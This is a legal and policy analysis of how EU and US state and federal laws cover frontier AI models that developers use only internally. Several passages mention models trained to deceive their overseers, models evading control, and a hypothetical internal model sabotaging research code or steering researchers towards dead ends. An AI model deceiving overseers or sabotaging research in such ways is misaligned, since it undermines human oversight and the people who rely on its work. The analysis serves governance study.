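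The test of controlled conditions is attractive because it would add the containment requirement that Article 2(6) lacks. REACH also exempts small quantities, partly because they limit how much of a substance can reach people, but AI has no obvious equivalent measure of quantity. Computing power is the nearest candidate, but an experiment that uses little of it can still involve a dangerous model if the researchers start from one that someone else has trained.

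Scale is also a poor guide to whether work is scientific. Pistillo acknowledges that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, is enormous and isn't meant to lead to a product. Other EU laws define scientific research differently. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, defines it broadly to include technological development and privately funded research, and doesn't refer to scale. A developer would prefer that definition because it might cover much commercial AI research, but the word "sole" in Article 2(6) and the contrast in Recital 25 would still limit how far the developer could rely on it.

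Purpose gives a clearer answer for most work, but not all. Suppose an AI system proposes a new way for models to learn, and its developer publishes the method as a general scientific finding, then uses it in a commercial model a year later. Whether the original research was product-oriented depends on what the developer intended at the time, which the developer itself may not have known. Pistillo accepts that the line is blurred and that REACH is only a starting point.

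### Three cases

In each of these three hypothetical cases, the developer has offices in the European Union and hasn't released the model anywhere. If it had already placed the model on the Union market, the duties for models would apply anyway.

In the first case, a research team trains a version of the company's model to deceive its overseers, then tests whether ordinary safety training removes the deception. Pistillo cites an experiment of this kind by Hubinger and colleagues, who built hidden harmful behaviour into models. Article 2(8) covers the team while it creates the model. Once the experiments begin, Article 2(6) probably applies, because the team made this version to study deception and uses it for nothing else.

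If one altered copy qualifies for the exemption, the company's original model doesn't automatically qualify too. The case is harder if the team leaves the original model unchanged and only builds a special research system around it. Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", so the system might be exempt while the model inside it remains covered. Pistillo leaves that question open. The team could also lose the exemption later, for example if the company used the deceptive model to improve monitoring software it sells, because science would no longer be the model's sole purpose.

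In the second case, the company gives all its engineers, including those in Dublin, a coding agent built on an unreleased model. Testing is over and the engineers rely on the agent every day. The agent is an AI system that the company has put into service for its own use in the Union, and Recital 97 treats the model as placed on the market. The research exemption in Article 2(6) doesn't apply, because the agent writes software for products.

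The company's best defence is the exception for purely internal processes. It could argue that the agent isn't essential because it served customers before the agent existed and could go back to human programmers. This argument gets weaker as the company relies more on the agent. A company whose agents write most of its code, as Anthropic reports its agents do, would struggle to keep its products running on the same terms without them. Neither Recital 97 nor the definitions specify how much reliance makes a process essential. Even if the defence succeeded for a weaker model, the sentence about systemic risk would probably defeat it for a frontier one. The Act therefore probably covers this model.

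If the company withdrew the agent from its Dublin office but staff there still worked with code that the agent had written in California, point (c) of Article 2(1) might bring the agent within the Act as an AI system. But point (c) doesn't mention models, and Recital 97 applies only if the company has put the system into service or made it available on the market. The company might then have some duties for the system but none for the model, and the model duties matter most here.

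In the third case, a small research team uses an unreleased model to design experiments, write training code and launch training runs for its successor. Such arrangements already exist. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models, had made the company's data centres, chip design and AI training more efficient, including the training of the models that AlphaEvolve runs on.

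Article 2(8) exempts work on the successor, which is still in development, but is a poor fit for the older model, which is already in use. Pistillo agrees with Kwon and Casper that Article 2(6) doesn't exempt the older model, because helping to build the next commercial model is product-oriented research. Kwon and Casper use the same two examples of exempt research as Pistillo, so they may not have reached this view independently.

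The developer's stronger argument rests on the exclusion in Article 3(63), since the older model is being used for research and development before any placement on the market. Recital 97 limits that exclusion to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. This team meets that condition, but the company with the coding agent doesn't. The developer could strengthen its position by keeping the model away from sales and customer support staff.

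Strangely, a model that helps create more capable models would then have a stronger case for exclusion than one that writes ordinary software, even though Recital 110 mentions models training other models among the risks from general-purpose AI. A court that considered the Act's purpose would probably try to avoid this result. On the wording alone, though, using a model to help create more capable ones is the least certain of the three cases, and the one that most concerns Pistillo.

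### What the Code of Practice requires, and when

Providers can voluntarily sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show how they will meet their duties under the Act. Its Safety and Security Chapter concerns models with systemic risk. The Code applies only to models that the Act covers, so signing it doesn't determine whether the Act covers an internal model.

Some commitments for a covered model begin well before release, but the provider makes the most detailed disclosure only when it places the model on the market.

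| Stage | What signatories commit to |
|---|---|
| Throughout the model's life, including development | Assess and reduce systemic risks; continue developing or using the model only if those risks are acceptable; report serious incidents |
| On placing the model on the market | Submit a Model Report with evaluation results, a description of the model's capabilities and an account of how the provider has used it |

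Signatories must also maintain a Safety and Security Framework, a high-level description of how they manage these risks. Kwon and Casper point out that each provider can define its own risk levels and decide what is acceptable. A provider could treat its internal environment as less risky and apply weaker safeguards there. Signatories must carry out further assessment when the computation used to train or run the model, or the model's affordances, cross certain thresholds. But they must update a Model Report only if they think a change is material, and a long series of small changes might never qualify.

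The early commitments mainly affect models that a company intends to sell. Such a company has to consider systemic risk during development, because Article 55 of the Act and the Code both apply this duty before the model is placed on the market. If a company never intends to release a model, its duties depend on whether internal use counts as placing the model on the market.

Kwon and Casper conclude that, for models used only internally, European regulators will mainly see the general framework and any incident reports. Regulators won't see Model Reports, because those are due when a model is placed on the market. This is hard to reconcile with Kwon and Casper's view that Recital 97 treats most internal models as placed on the market. If building a model into an internal system counts as market placement for the purpose of applying the Act, it arguably counts for the Model Report too. Signatories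 have an obvious incentive to prefer the interpretation under which no Model Report is due.

Regulators may still learn about internal models from the reports on public ones. A Model Report has to describe how the provider has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It also has to outline how the provider plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. If an unreleased model is helping with that development, the report might reveal its existence. The Code treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, so the provider also has to assess a covered model for it.

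### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini, the Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require providers to reduce risks and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

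As of late October 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have published a decision, fine or formal statement about a model used only by its developer. The question has become more pressing since the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident, and warns companies not to assume that such models are out of scope. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the incident to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The paper argues that the Act required this incident to be reported but may not require the same for future ones. The disclosure is only weak evidence about scope, since a company may inform a regulator without accepting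 that it has to.

The AI Office could test whether the Act covers internal models without waiting for another incident. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the office's first formal power is to require documents from any provider of a general-purpose model under Article 91, with fines for incomplete or misleading answers. Every large developer that sells a model in Europe is such a provider, so the AI Office could also ask one of them for documents about its unreleased models. The developer would have to hand them over or argue that Article 91 doesn't extend to models it has never placed on the market.

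## What do American laws require of internal use?

Three American states refer to internal use in the operative text of their laws, whereas European coverage of unreleased models depends heavily on a recital. California's SB 53 was the first of the three laws and took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois followed with laws built on the same core template, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. In all three states, a company has to publish a report on a model only when it releases the model. Most of what it has to disclose about internal use goes to a state agency in confidence.

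### Which developers SB 53 covers

The statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes fine-tuning and other later changes. If a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for the original training run and another 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the model crosses the threshold, even if no customer has access to it. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

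Coverage therefore depends on computation and company size, and it can begin while a model is still in training. But the main duties on internal use apply only to large developers. A laboratory that raised billions from investors and used its models only for its own research could stay below $500 million in revenue, and it would then have no duty to write a safety framework or tell the state about internal risks. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, although the statute's civil penalties apply only to large developers. A laboratory owned by a big technology company couldn't avoid the main duties this way, because its parent's revenue counts.

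### What "deploy" leaves out

Under SB 53, deploying a frontier model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A company's own employees are presumably not third parties, so giving them the model doesn't count as deployment.

The definition also excludes giving a model to a third party for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating it. A developer can therefore send an unreleased model to outside testers without deploying it. This makes sense because the developer would otherwise have to publish its report on the model before the testers had contributed to it. The exclusion is harder to apply to a customer trial. If a bank uses an unreleased model for its own work and sends comments to the developer at the end of the month, the primary purpose is probably use, but the developer could call it evaluation.

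A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report covers basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. If the company never releases the model, it doesn't have to publish this report. Even when a report is due, the statute doesn't expressly require the company to describe how it used the model before release, information that the EU's Code of Practice calls for.

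### What large developers must do before release

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, a document that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. Three of the ten required topics directly concern models that the company hasn't released:

- how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight
- how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally"
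- how it protects the weights of unreleased models from theft or tampering

Under SB 53, the developer has to follow its own framework, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. However, the statute lists the topics a framework must cover without requiring particular safeguards, so a company could comply by describing a modest procedure and following it exactly. Unlike the EU directive on contained use, SB 53 doesn't require specific containment measures or consent.

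The threshold for catastrophic risk is also high. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition expressly includes risks from development, storage and use, so it covers internal models. But an internal agent that could do at most $20 million of damage to another company's servers would fall below the threshold.

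Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they choose another reasonable schedule and inform the office in writing. Only staff who need the information may see the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law.

The statute doesn't specify how long a summary must be, what it must contain or how often the developer must assess the risk. A developer that did no assessment in a quarter might have nothing to send. If the developer had committed to an assessment in its framework, though, skipping it would be a violation.

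Suppose again that a company's agents use an unreleased model to launch training runs, and that the company sends its summaries at the end of each quarter. If the agents start work in early October, the state may first learn of them in late December, after nearly three months in which it had no opportunity to object. The company wouldn't have to publish a report if it lent the model to outside testers in November, but it would if it sold access to ten banks in January.

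Employees may be the state's best source of information in the meantime, because an internal model has no customers who could notice a problem. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger to the Attorney General or federal authorities. An engineer who only uses the model doesn't have this protection. However, any employee in California can report suspected violations of SB 53 without retaliation, according to METR's comparison of these laws, updated on 28 July 2026.

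### When is internal use "extensive"?

All three state laws use the word "extensively" in the same place, but none defines it. The word affects only when a company must review its safeguards. The duties to manage internal risk and send summaries also apply to lighter use.

A company could measure the extent of use by the number of staff using a model, the computing power consumed or the range of tasks, and these measures can conflict. Suppose one company gives 2,000 employees a model for drafting emails, while another lets three researchers run a model that launches training runs day and night. The first has more users, but the second may use far more computing power and gives its model much wider permissions. The second company's use ought to matter more under a law on catastrophic risk, yet the ordinary meaning of "extensively" fits the first at least as well. OpenAI's research organisation,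 where agents already log more working time than people, surely uses agents extensively.

The timing of the review is also a problem, because the review is part of a decision and internal use can grow without anyone making one. For example, forty testers might get access, then their colleagues ask for it, and within weeks the whole engineering department depends on the model. A company could avoid this by setting a clear threshold in its framework, such as a review before anyone outside the testing team gets access, and it would then have to keep to that threshold. But it could also just repeat the statute's wording and decide later what it meant.

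A California court could still reject a very narrow reading, since SB 53 requires a liberal interpretation in line with its purposes. The statute's update procedure is less likely to help. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes each year, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer.

### New York adds registration

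New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment replacing its text on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Analyses from January 2026 may therefore describe rules that never took effect. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment added the quarterly summaries on internal use. But MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that the final law lacks the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

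The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely copies California's definitions and duties on internal use. Its largest addition is a registration requirement. A large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. A large frontier developer that runs a model only for its own staff in Manhattan is operating it in New York, so it must register even if the model has no customers.

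A developer's registration statement must identify the company, its offices, its main owners and three people to contact. It doesn't have to list the company's models, so the state wouldn't necessarily know what the company was running. The penalty for failing to register is $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million.

New York gives its regulator somewhat more control than California does. Developers send their summaries on internal use to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, and must get its agreement to depart from the three-month schedule. The office can share these summaries with other government bodies, whereas California's provision on sharing mentions only incident reports and reports from employees. The office can also write rules to implement the law, so it could define "extensively".

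New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so, while California allows 15 days after discovery. Both states' reporting forms ask whether the incident was associated with internal use.

The Act exempts accredited universities in New York when they do academic AI research. The exemption depends on who does the research, so a company can't use it by describing its internal work as science.

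### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its audit requirement begins a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The enrolled text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also delays the framework requirement until 2028. Registration begins in 2027, and the quarterly summaries on internal use apparently do too, since the provision on summaries sets no later date. Illinois may therefore receive summaries of risk assessments for a year before the law requires a framework for making them. Most of these companies will already have a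 framework because of SB 53.

The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee can't depend on the result. It must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer may require it to read them on the premises and take no copies. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

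METR describes this as a procedural audit, which checks whether a developer followed the required processes rather than whether its models are safe. The audit covers every requirement in the law's section on frameworks, including the duty to send summaries on internal use. An auditor could therefore find that a company had missed a quarterly summary, or had given an agent to its whole staff without the review it had committed to in its framework. But if the company had carried out the review and approved an agent with dangerously wide permissions, the auditor would have no clear mandate to object.

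Even so, the Illinois audit requirement improves on California's law for internal models, because an auditor can read the assessment behind a summary, while the Californian office may see only the summary. Illinois regulators may see less than the auditor, because their copy of the audit report can be redacted.

The audit provisions seem to assume that companies release their models. A developer must keep the full audit report for as long as a frontier model "is deployed", plus five years. Since deployment means making a model available to a third party, it is unclear how long a developer with only internal models would have to keep the report.

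### Two federal bills

One bill in Congress would restrict the release of AI systems, and a newer one would require outside assessment of their internal use. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the first, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), in September 2025. It defines deploying a system as releasing it, selling it or otherwise giving access to it "outside the custody of the developer". Unlike SB 53, it makes no exception for evaluation, so giving outside testers access to a model could count as deployment.

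The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Nobody could deploy a system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations without taking part. The bill may also cover internal models, although its definition of deployment seems to exclude them, because the duty to take part falls on every covered developer. That term includes a company taking steps to start a training run. The department could ask for the model's code, training data and weights, and a company that refused would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

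A developer could resist this by arguing that it didn't build an internal system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", another part of the definition. If that argument failed, the government could examine an unreleased model much more closely than any of the three states can, but it still couldn't use the ban on deployment to stop the company from running the model internally.

The newer bill, Representative Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026; text dated 22 July 2026), defines deployment much as California does but drops the word "extensively". A large developer's framework would have to describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to use a model internally at all. Developers would send the Department of Commerce summaries on internal use every three months unless the department agreed to another schedule.

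The bill also changes the test for size. A developer would count as large if, over the previous three years, its revenue exceeded $50 million and it spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. A well-funded laboratory that SB 53 misses would be more likely to qualify, although one with no revenue still wouldn't.

The largest companies would face a stricter check than the Illinois audit. Those with three-year revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion would have to hire a government-licensed verification organisation. The organisation would assess whether their safeguards were adequate, recommend corrections and report to the department and the company at the same time, at least every six months. The bill expressly applies these requirements to internal use.

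In this bill, "adequate" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Illinois auditor doesn't have to make that kind of substantive judgement. It is hard to make for an internal research model, because the company gets most of the immediate benefit while outsiders bear much of the risk.

| Law or bill | Trigger | Internal duty | Recipient | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
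| SB 53, California | Training above 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Framework, review before extensive use, quarterly summaries | Office of Emergency Services | No routine check; Attorney General can sue |
| RAISE Act, New York (from 2027) | Same thresholds, with a model developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same, plus registration | Office in the Department of Financial Services | No routine check; Attorney General can sue |
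| SB 315, Illinois (from 2027, in stages) | Same thresholds | Same, plus registration | Emergency Management Agency | Annual procedural audit from 2028 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Steps to start a training run above 10²⁶ operations | Join the programme and supply materials on request | Department of Energy | Government testing |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Training computation, revenue and AI spending | Framework, review before any internal use, quarterly summaries | Department of Commerce | Annual audit; licensed verifiers for the largest companies |

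### SB 53 in practice

The public has little evidence of how California's duties on internal use have worked, partly because SB 53 keeps developers' summaries confidential. The Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report from January 2027, but the statute requires the report to cover critical safety incidents, not the summaries. Outsiders may still not know how many developers have sent summaries or whether the summaries contain anything useful.

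Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This is an advocacy group's prediction, made before the law took effect, but the statute's wording supports it. California's Office of Emergency Services can receive summaries and must protect them, but it has no express power to inspect a developer or demand the assessment behind a summary.

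*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank with Scott Singer as lead writer, takes a more favourable view. It describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. Verification still looks weak. The report treats basic choices as unsettled, including which companies the rules should cover and how detailed frameworks should be. It also urges California to build its evaluation capacity and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

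The same report lists recursive self-improvement among the challenges that California has yet to address. Companies would probably pursue it largely through internal use, so SB 53's checks are weakest where some of the most consequential work may happen. One of the report's writers now works for the Office of Emergency Services and another for Anthropic, while a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. These contributors may be inclined to judge SB 53 kindly, which makes the gaps they identify more credible.

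## What does a lighter rule for internal use protect, and what loopholes does it open?

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required developers to publish their assessments of risks from internal use. Companies fiercely opposed this requirement, Transformer reports, and legislators dropped it during negotiations. A California State Assembly analysis lists the change among the bill's amendments. It also records that the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed it unless amended. Anthropic supported the bill.

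### The case for lighter rules

The industry's written objections mostly concern rules on developing AI in general. CalChamber (2024), California's chamber of commerce, led a coalition against SB 1047, an earlier frontier AI bill that the governor vetoed. The coalition objected that the bill regulated AI technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications", and warned that holding back Californian developers would leave the state more exposed to dangerous models built elsewhere. BSA, a trade association for software companies, similarly feared that SB 53 would stifle frontier development in California while it continued elsewhere. Both arguments support leaving a developer alone until someone uses its model for something risky, though neither is specifically about internal use.

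A more direct argument for lighter internal rules is that the developer has more control over the users and the model. A public chatbot may have millions of users whom the developer can't identify, while an internal model might have a few thousand, all employees whose activity the company can log and whom it can dismiss. The company can also withdraw an internal model quickly because no customers depend on it, whereas a developer that has published a model's weights can't recall them. When an unreleased OpenAI model misbehaved, the company took it offline until researchers could control it better, even though staff liked the model and losing it slowed their work.

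Researchers also need to be able to try ideas that might fail. Anthropic told Axios that it trains and evaluates many exploratory versions of its models that it doesn't plan to release. Suppose a company trains 50 of these a year and a full risk report takes ten people two weeks (these numbers are invented). Reporting on every version would take 1,000 weeks of staff time, or about 20 years of one person's work, and many of the reports would describe models that nobody used again. Kwon and Casper, who criticise current gaps in oversight, accept that a badly drawn rule could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments.

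Some safety research requires models that would be irresponsible to release. Researchers can't find out how much a model could help someone build a biological weapon if it refuses every relevant question. Their work can also look a lot like misuse. One of Anthropic's models searched a large set of conversations for harmful biological content and flagged 1,197 as high risk. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), 757 of them came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour so the company can fix it. A rule requiring the public filters on all internal use would have interfered with that testing.

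Internal use can reveal problems while there is still time to act on them. Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No* (2026) describes how Anthropic decided against a broad release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that by the company's account had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. Anthropic instead gave it to organisations that maintain critical software, so they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) disputes much of the company's reasoning about risk but still considers properly monitored pilot use valuable. If the full duties applied from the first day of internal use, a company would have less reason to run a long pilot and might release the model sooner, leaving its customers to find the faults.

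A lighter rule can also help protect companies' secrets. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that models, training methods and evaluations represent large investments, and that information given to a regulator could reach competitors through a security breach or a public records law. Disclosure can also create safety risks. Anthropic redacts its public risk reports to protect commercially sensitive information and to avoid helping people misuse its models.

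Finally, a release is easy to date, so the developer and the regulator do not have to argue about what the model was doing in the months before it.

These are good arguments, but they justify different concessions. A small number of known users justifies fewer precautions against misuse by strangers, but it doesn't reduce the harm a model might do without any user intending it. The research argument supports relief for short experiments but is much weaker for a model that a whole engineering department relies on. Trade secrets can be protected by keeping reports confidential, as California does, without exempting companies from reporting.

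### A released model and its unreleased twin

In a hypothetical example, a company finishes two identical models on 1 January 2027 and gives its engineers access to both that day. It releases one on 1 March, never releases the other, and retires both at the end of the year.

| Date | Released model | Unreleased twin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Internal use begins; no duties | Internal use begins; no duties |
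| 30 January | First government review, if the rule requires one 30 days before release | No duties |
| 1 March | Release; duties begin after 59 days of use | No duties |
| 31 December | Company retires the model | Company retires the model, with no duties having applied |

Under a rule triggered by release, the released model goes without scrutiny for about a sixth of its working life. Its unreleased twin is never scrutinized, although it has the same capabilities and the same engineers have used it for the same work. The company could also delay scrutiny by postponing the release. Moving it to 1 June would let the company use the model for 151 days before its duties began.

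Requiring advance notice helps only with the released model. The White House has asked developers to submit their most powerful models for assessment 30 days before release, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. In this example, the government would see the released model on 30 January, after 29 days of internal use, and would have no reason to ask for the twin.

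Under SB 53, the company would have to publish a transparency report for the released model by 1 March but would never have to publish one for the twin. Its confidential summaries of internal risk could cover both models, but if it sends them at the end of each quarter, the state would receive the first on 31 March, a month after the public gained access to the released model.

### Does commercial pressure force a release?

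One objection is that the twin is unrealistic. Training a frontier model is very expensive, investors expect revenue, and a company that keeps its best model to itself may lose customers to a rival. If so, a release trigger would eventually catch every important model, and waiting for release would allow a few months of unregulated use. METR's estimate of a short average lead for internal models gives this some support. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* adds to that support, citing an Axios investigation that found fears among staff at both companies that executives will put profit before safety.

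The twin has a real counterpart in Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 and has no current plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff use it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. The Next Web reports that it had not gone through the company's full set of pre-deployment tests. Anthropic's testing therefore also seems to depend partly on whether it intends to release a model.

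Model 2 could also be worth more to Anthropic as a researcher than as a product. It scored only about 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general capability index, which thezvi estimates is about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Thezvi guesses that Anthropic didn't give it a full range of general skills because it was meant for internal work. He also suggests that Anthropic may have considered it too dangerous to release, or worried that a release would help competitors. There is no sign that the company was trying to avoid regulation, but a rule triggered by release wouldn't cover an unreleased model, whatever the developer's motive.

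Commercial pressure requires a company to sell something, but it can sell its second-best model and use the best to build the next one. Stix and colleagues predicted in 2025 that companies would reduce external deployment for competitive gain, because automated research helps the leading company extend its lead. They thought some of the most capable systems might only ever be used internally. After Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* raised the same possibility. By November 2026, staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, according to Daily Sabah.

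So the reply probably holds for most models, but not for those a company considers too valuable or too dangerous to sell. The dangerous models are a particular problem for a release trigger, because a regulator would most want to examine the models that a careful company withholds. In April 2026 Anthropic refused to release Mythos Preview publicly until it had safeguards for the model's most dangerous capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Meanwhile, Anthropic used the model heavily for its own coding and data generation. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by OpenAI, explains that OpenAI is also holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needs more time to meet the company's safety standards.

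Withholding these models was probably right, and a rule that punished it would be bad. But an Anthropic spokesperson accepted that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, likewise argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases.

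### Loopholes visible in company practice

Companies have forgone or limited the release of some models, such as Model 2 and Mythos Preview, while using them internally. They also already do two other things that would weaken a lighter rule for internal use, although there is no evidence that they do either to escape a legal duty.

One loophole is to give outsiders internal access. Anthropic hires people through outside vendors to converse with its models and rate their answers. From May 2025 until April 2026, a setting intended only for internal use turned off both blocking and logging by the filters that should block help with biological weapons on these platforms. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The vendors, not Anthropic, vetted these people, and Anthropic conceded that many vendors' screening could not have stopped the kind of people the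 filters were meant to stop.

Anthropic had treated tens of thousands of people it hadn't vetted as internal users. It found no clearly concerning misuse and thought it very unlikely that the lapse had increased real-world risk, but the lapse undermines the argument that internal users are few and known. The law might also treat such people as internal users. A developer could argue that giving an unreleased model to 50,000 paid raters isn't deployment because it falls under SB 53's exclusion for development and evaluation.

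Giving selected partners access to a model also blurs the boundary between internal use and public release. Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft were among the organisations with access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic calls this a limited-release research preview and says the model isn't available for general access. California would probably count it as deployment, since these companies are third parties using the model for their own security work. A law triggered by public release would not apply, even though several of the world's largest companies were using the model on critical software.

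The other practice is to keep a model inside the company but release what it produces. Since Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, customers may depend on code from a model they can't use. Daily Sabah reports that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems. Proofs are fairly harmless because other mathematicians can check them, but code is harder to check, and a fault in it may go unnoticed until it causes damage.

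An internal model's most important output may be another model. Suppose the unreleased twin writes training code in February for a successor that the company releases on 1 September. A release trigger would subject the successor to scrutiny seven months after the twin wrote the code, and would never apply to the twin. Transformer describes how a capable model could sabotage research code, change a few numbers or lead researchers towards dead ends without doing anything dramatic. Tests on the successor might reveal the resulting fault, but a regulator who examined only the successor would have trouble tracing it to a model the regulator didn't know existed.

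### Loopholes inferred from the wording of laws

No developer appears to have publicly relied on any of the following arguments to keep an internal model outside a law. The arguments are still plausible, because the wording of the laws leaves room for them and companies would benefit.

If a legal exemption covered research, a company could try to qualify by describing operational work as research. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was part of its "standard R&D process", although staff also relied on it for everyday coding. Both descriptions can be accurate because research is a large part of an AI company's ordinary business. Anthropic was answering a journalist, not claiming an exemption, but a company seeking one could describe its work the same way.

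Internal use can also grow without anyone deciding to deploy the model, and Kwon and Casper point out that there is then no single moment that could trigger a law. A company can choose to create such a moment. OpenAI now separates research, in which it trains, tests and uses models in restricted environments, from internal deployment, in which employees use them for "practical work". A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment. But OpenAI decides what counts as practical work, and a model can do a great deal of valuable research without leaving the first stage.

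A developer could also stretch the word "internal" to cover its affiliates. A laboratory with a large parent company could give its newest model to all of the parent's staff, who might outnumber its own many times over. SB 53 includes affiliates' revenue when it measures a developer's size, but that doesn't settle whether an affiliate is a third party for deployment purposes. If affiliates aren't third parties, the largest corporate groups could have the widest internal use.

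Location matters more for internal models than for released ones. A company that wants Californian or European customers has to follow the rules of those markets wherever it trains its models. An internal model has no customers, so the law has to depend on something else, such as where the company, its staff or its servers are, or where people use the model's output. Some of these are easy to move. A developer could run the model on foreign servers and restrict access to staff in a country without such rules, while continuing to sell older models everywhere. CalChamber and BSA argued against regulation by warning that development would continue outside California, but that risk is equally a reason to avoid rules that depend on server location.

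### Kwon and Casper's three gaps

Kwon and Casper compared the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill as they stood in January 2026. They found the same three gaps in all of them, to differing degrees. They attribute these gaps to assumptions from product law: that development ends before deployment begins, that risk comes from external use, and that duties should start when a product reaches the market.

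Most of the loopholes above depend on the scope gap, which is uncertainty about whether internal use triggers a duty. Research exemptions, narrow definitions of deployment and thresholds that companies set for themselves all contribute to this uncertainty.

The second gap is that a one-time assessment soon goes out of date, because staff can keep changing an internal system. They can also split it into variants that develop separately. Requiring a new assessment after every material change may not help, because the company decides which changes are material.

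Small changes can add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company counts a change as material if it improves performance by at least 5%, and that its engineers make 60 improvements of 1% each. None of them is material, but together they improve performance by about 80%. A rule could avoid this by requiring companies to compare the current system with the one last assessed instead of the previous version. Quarterly summaries also limit the problem, but a system can change a lot in three months.

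The information gap makes the other two harder to detect. When a company releases a model, customers complain about it, researchers probe it and competitors compare it with their own, so a regulator can learn a good deal without the developer's cooperation. An internal model produces none of this evidence. Outsiders know about Model 2, for example, because Anthropic chose to write about it.

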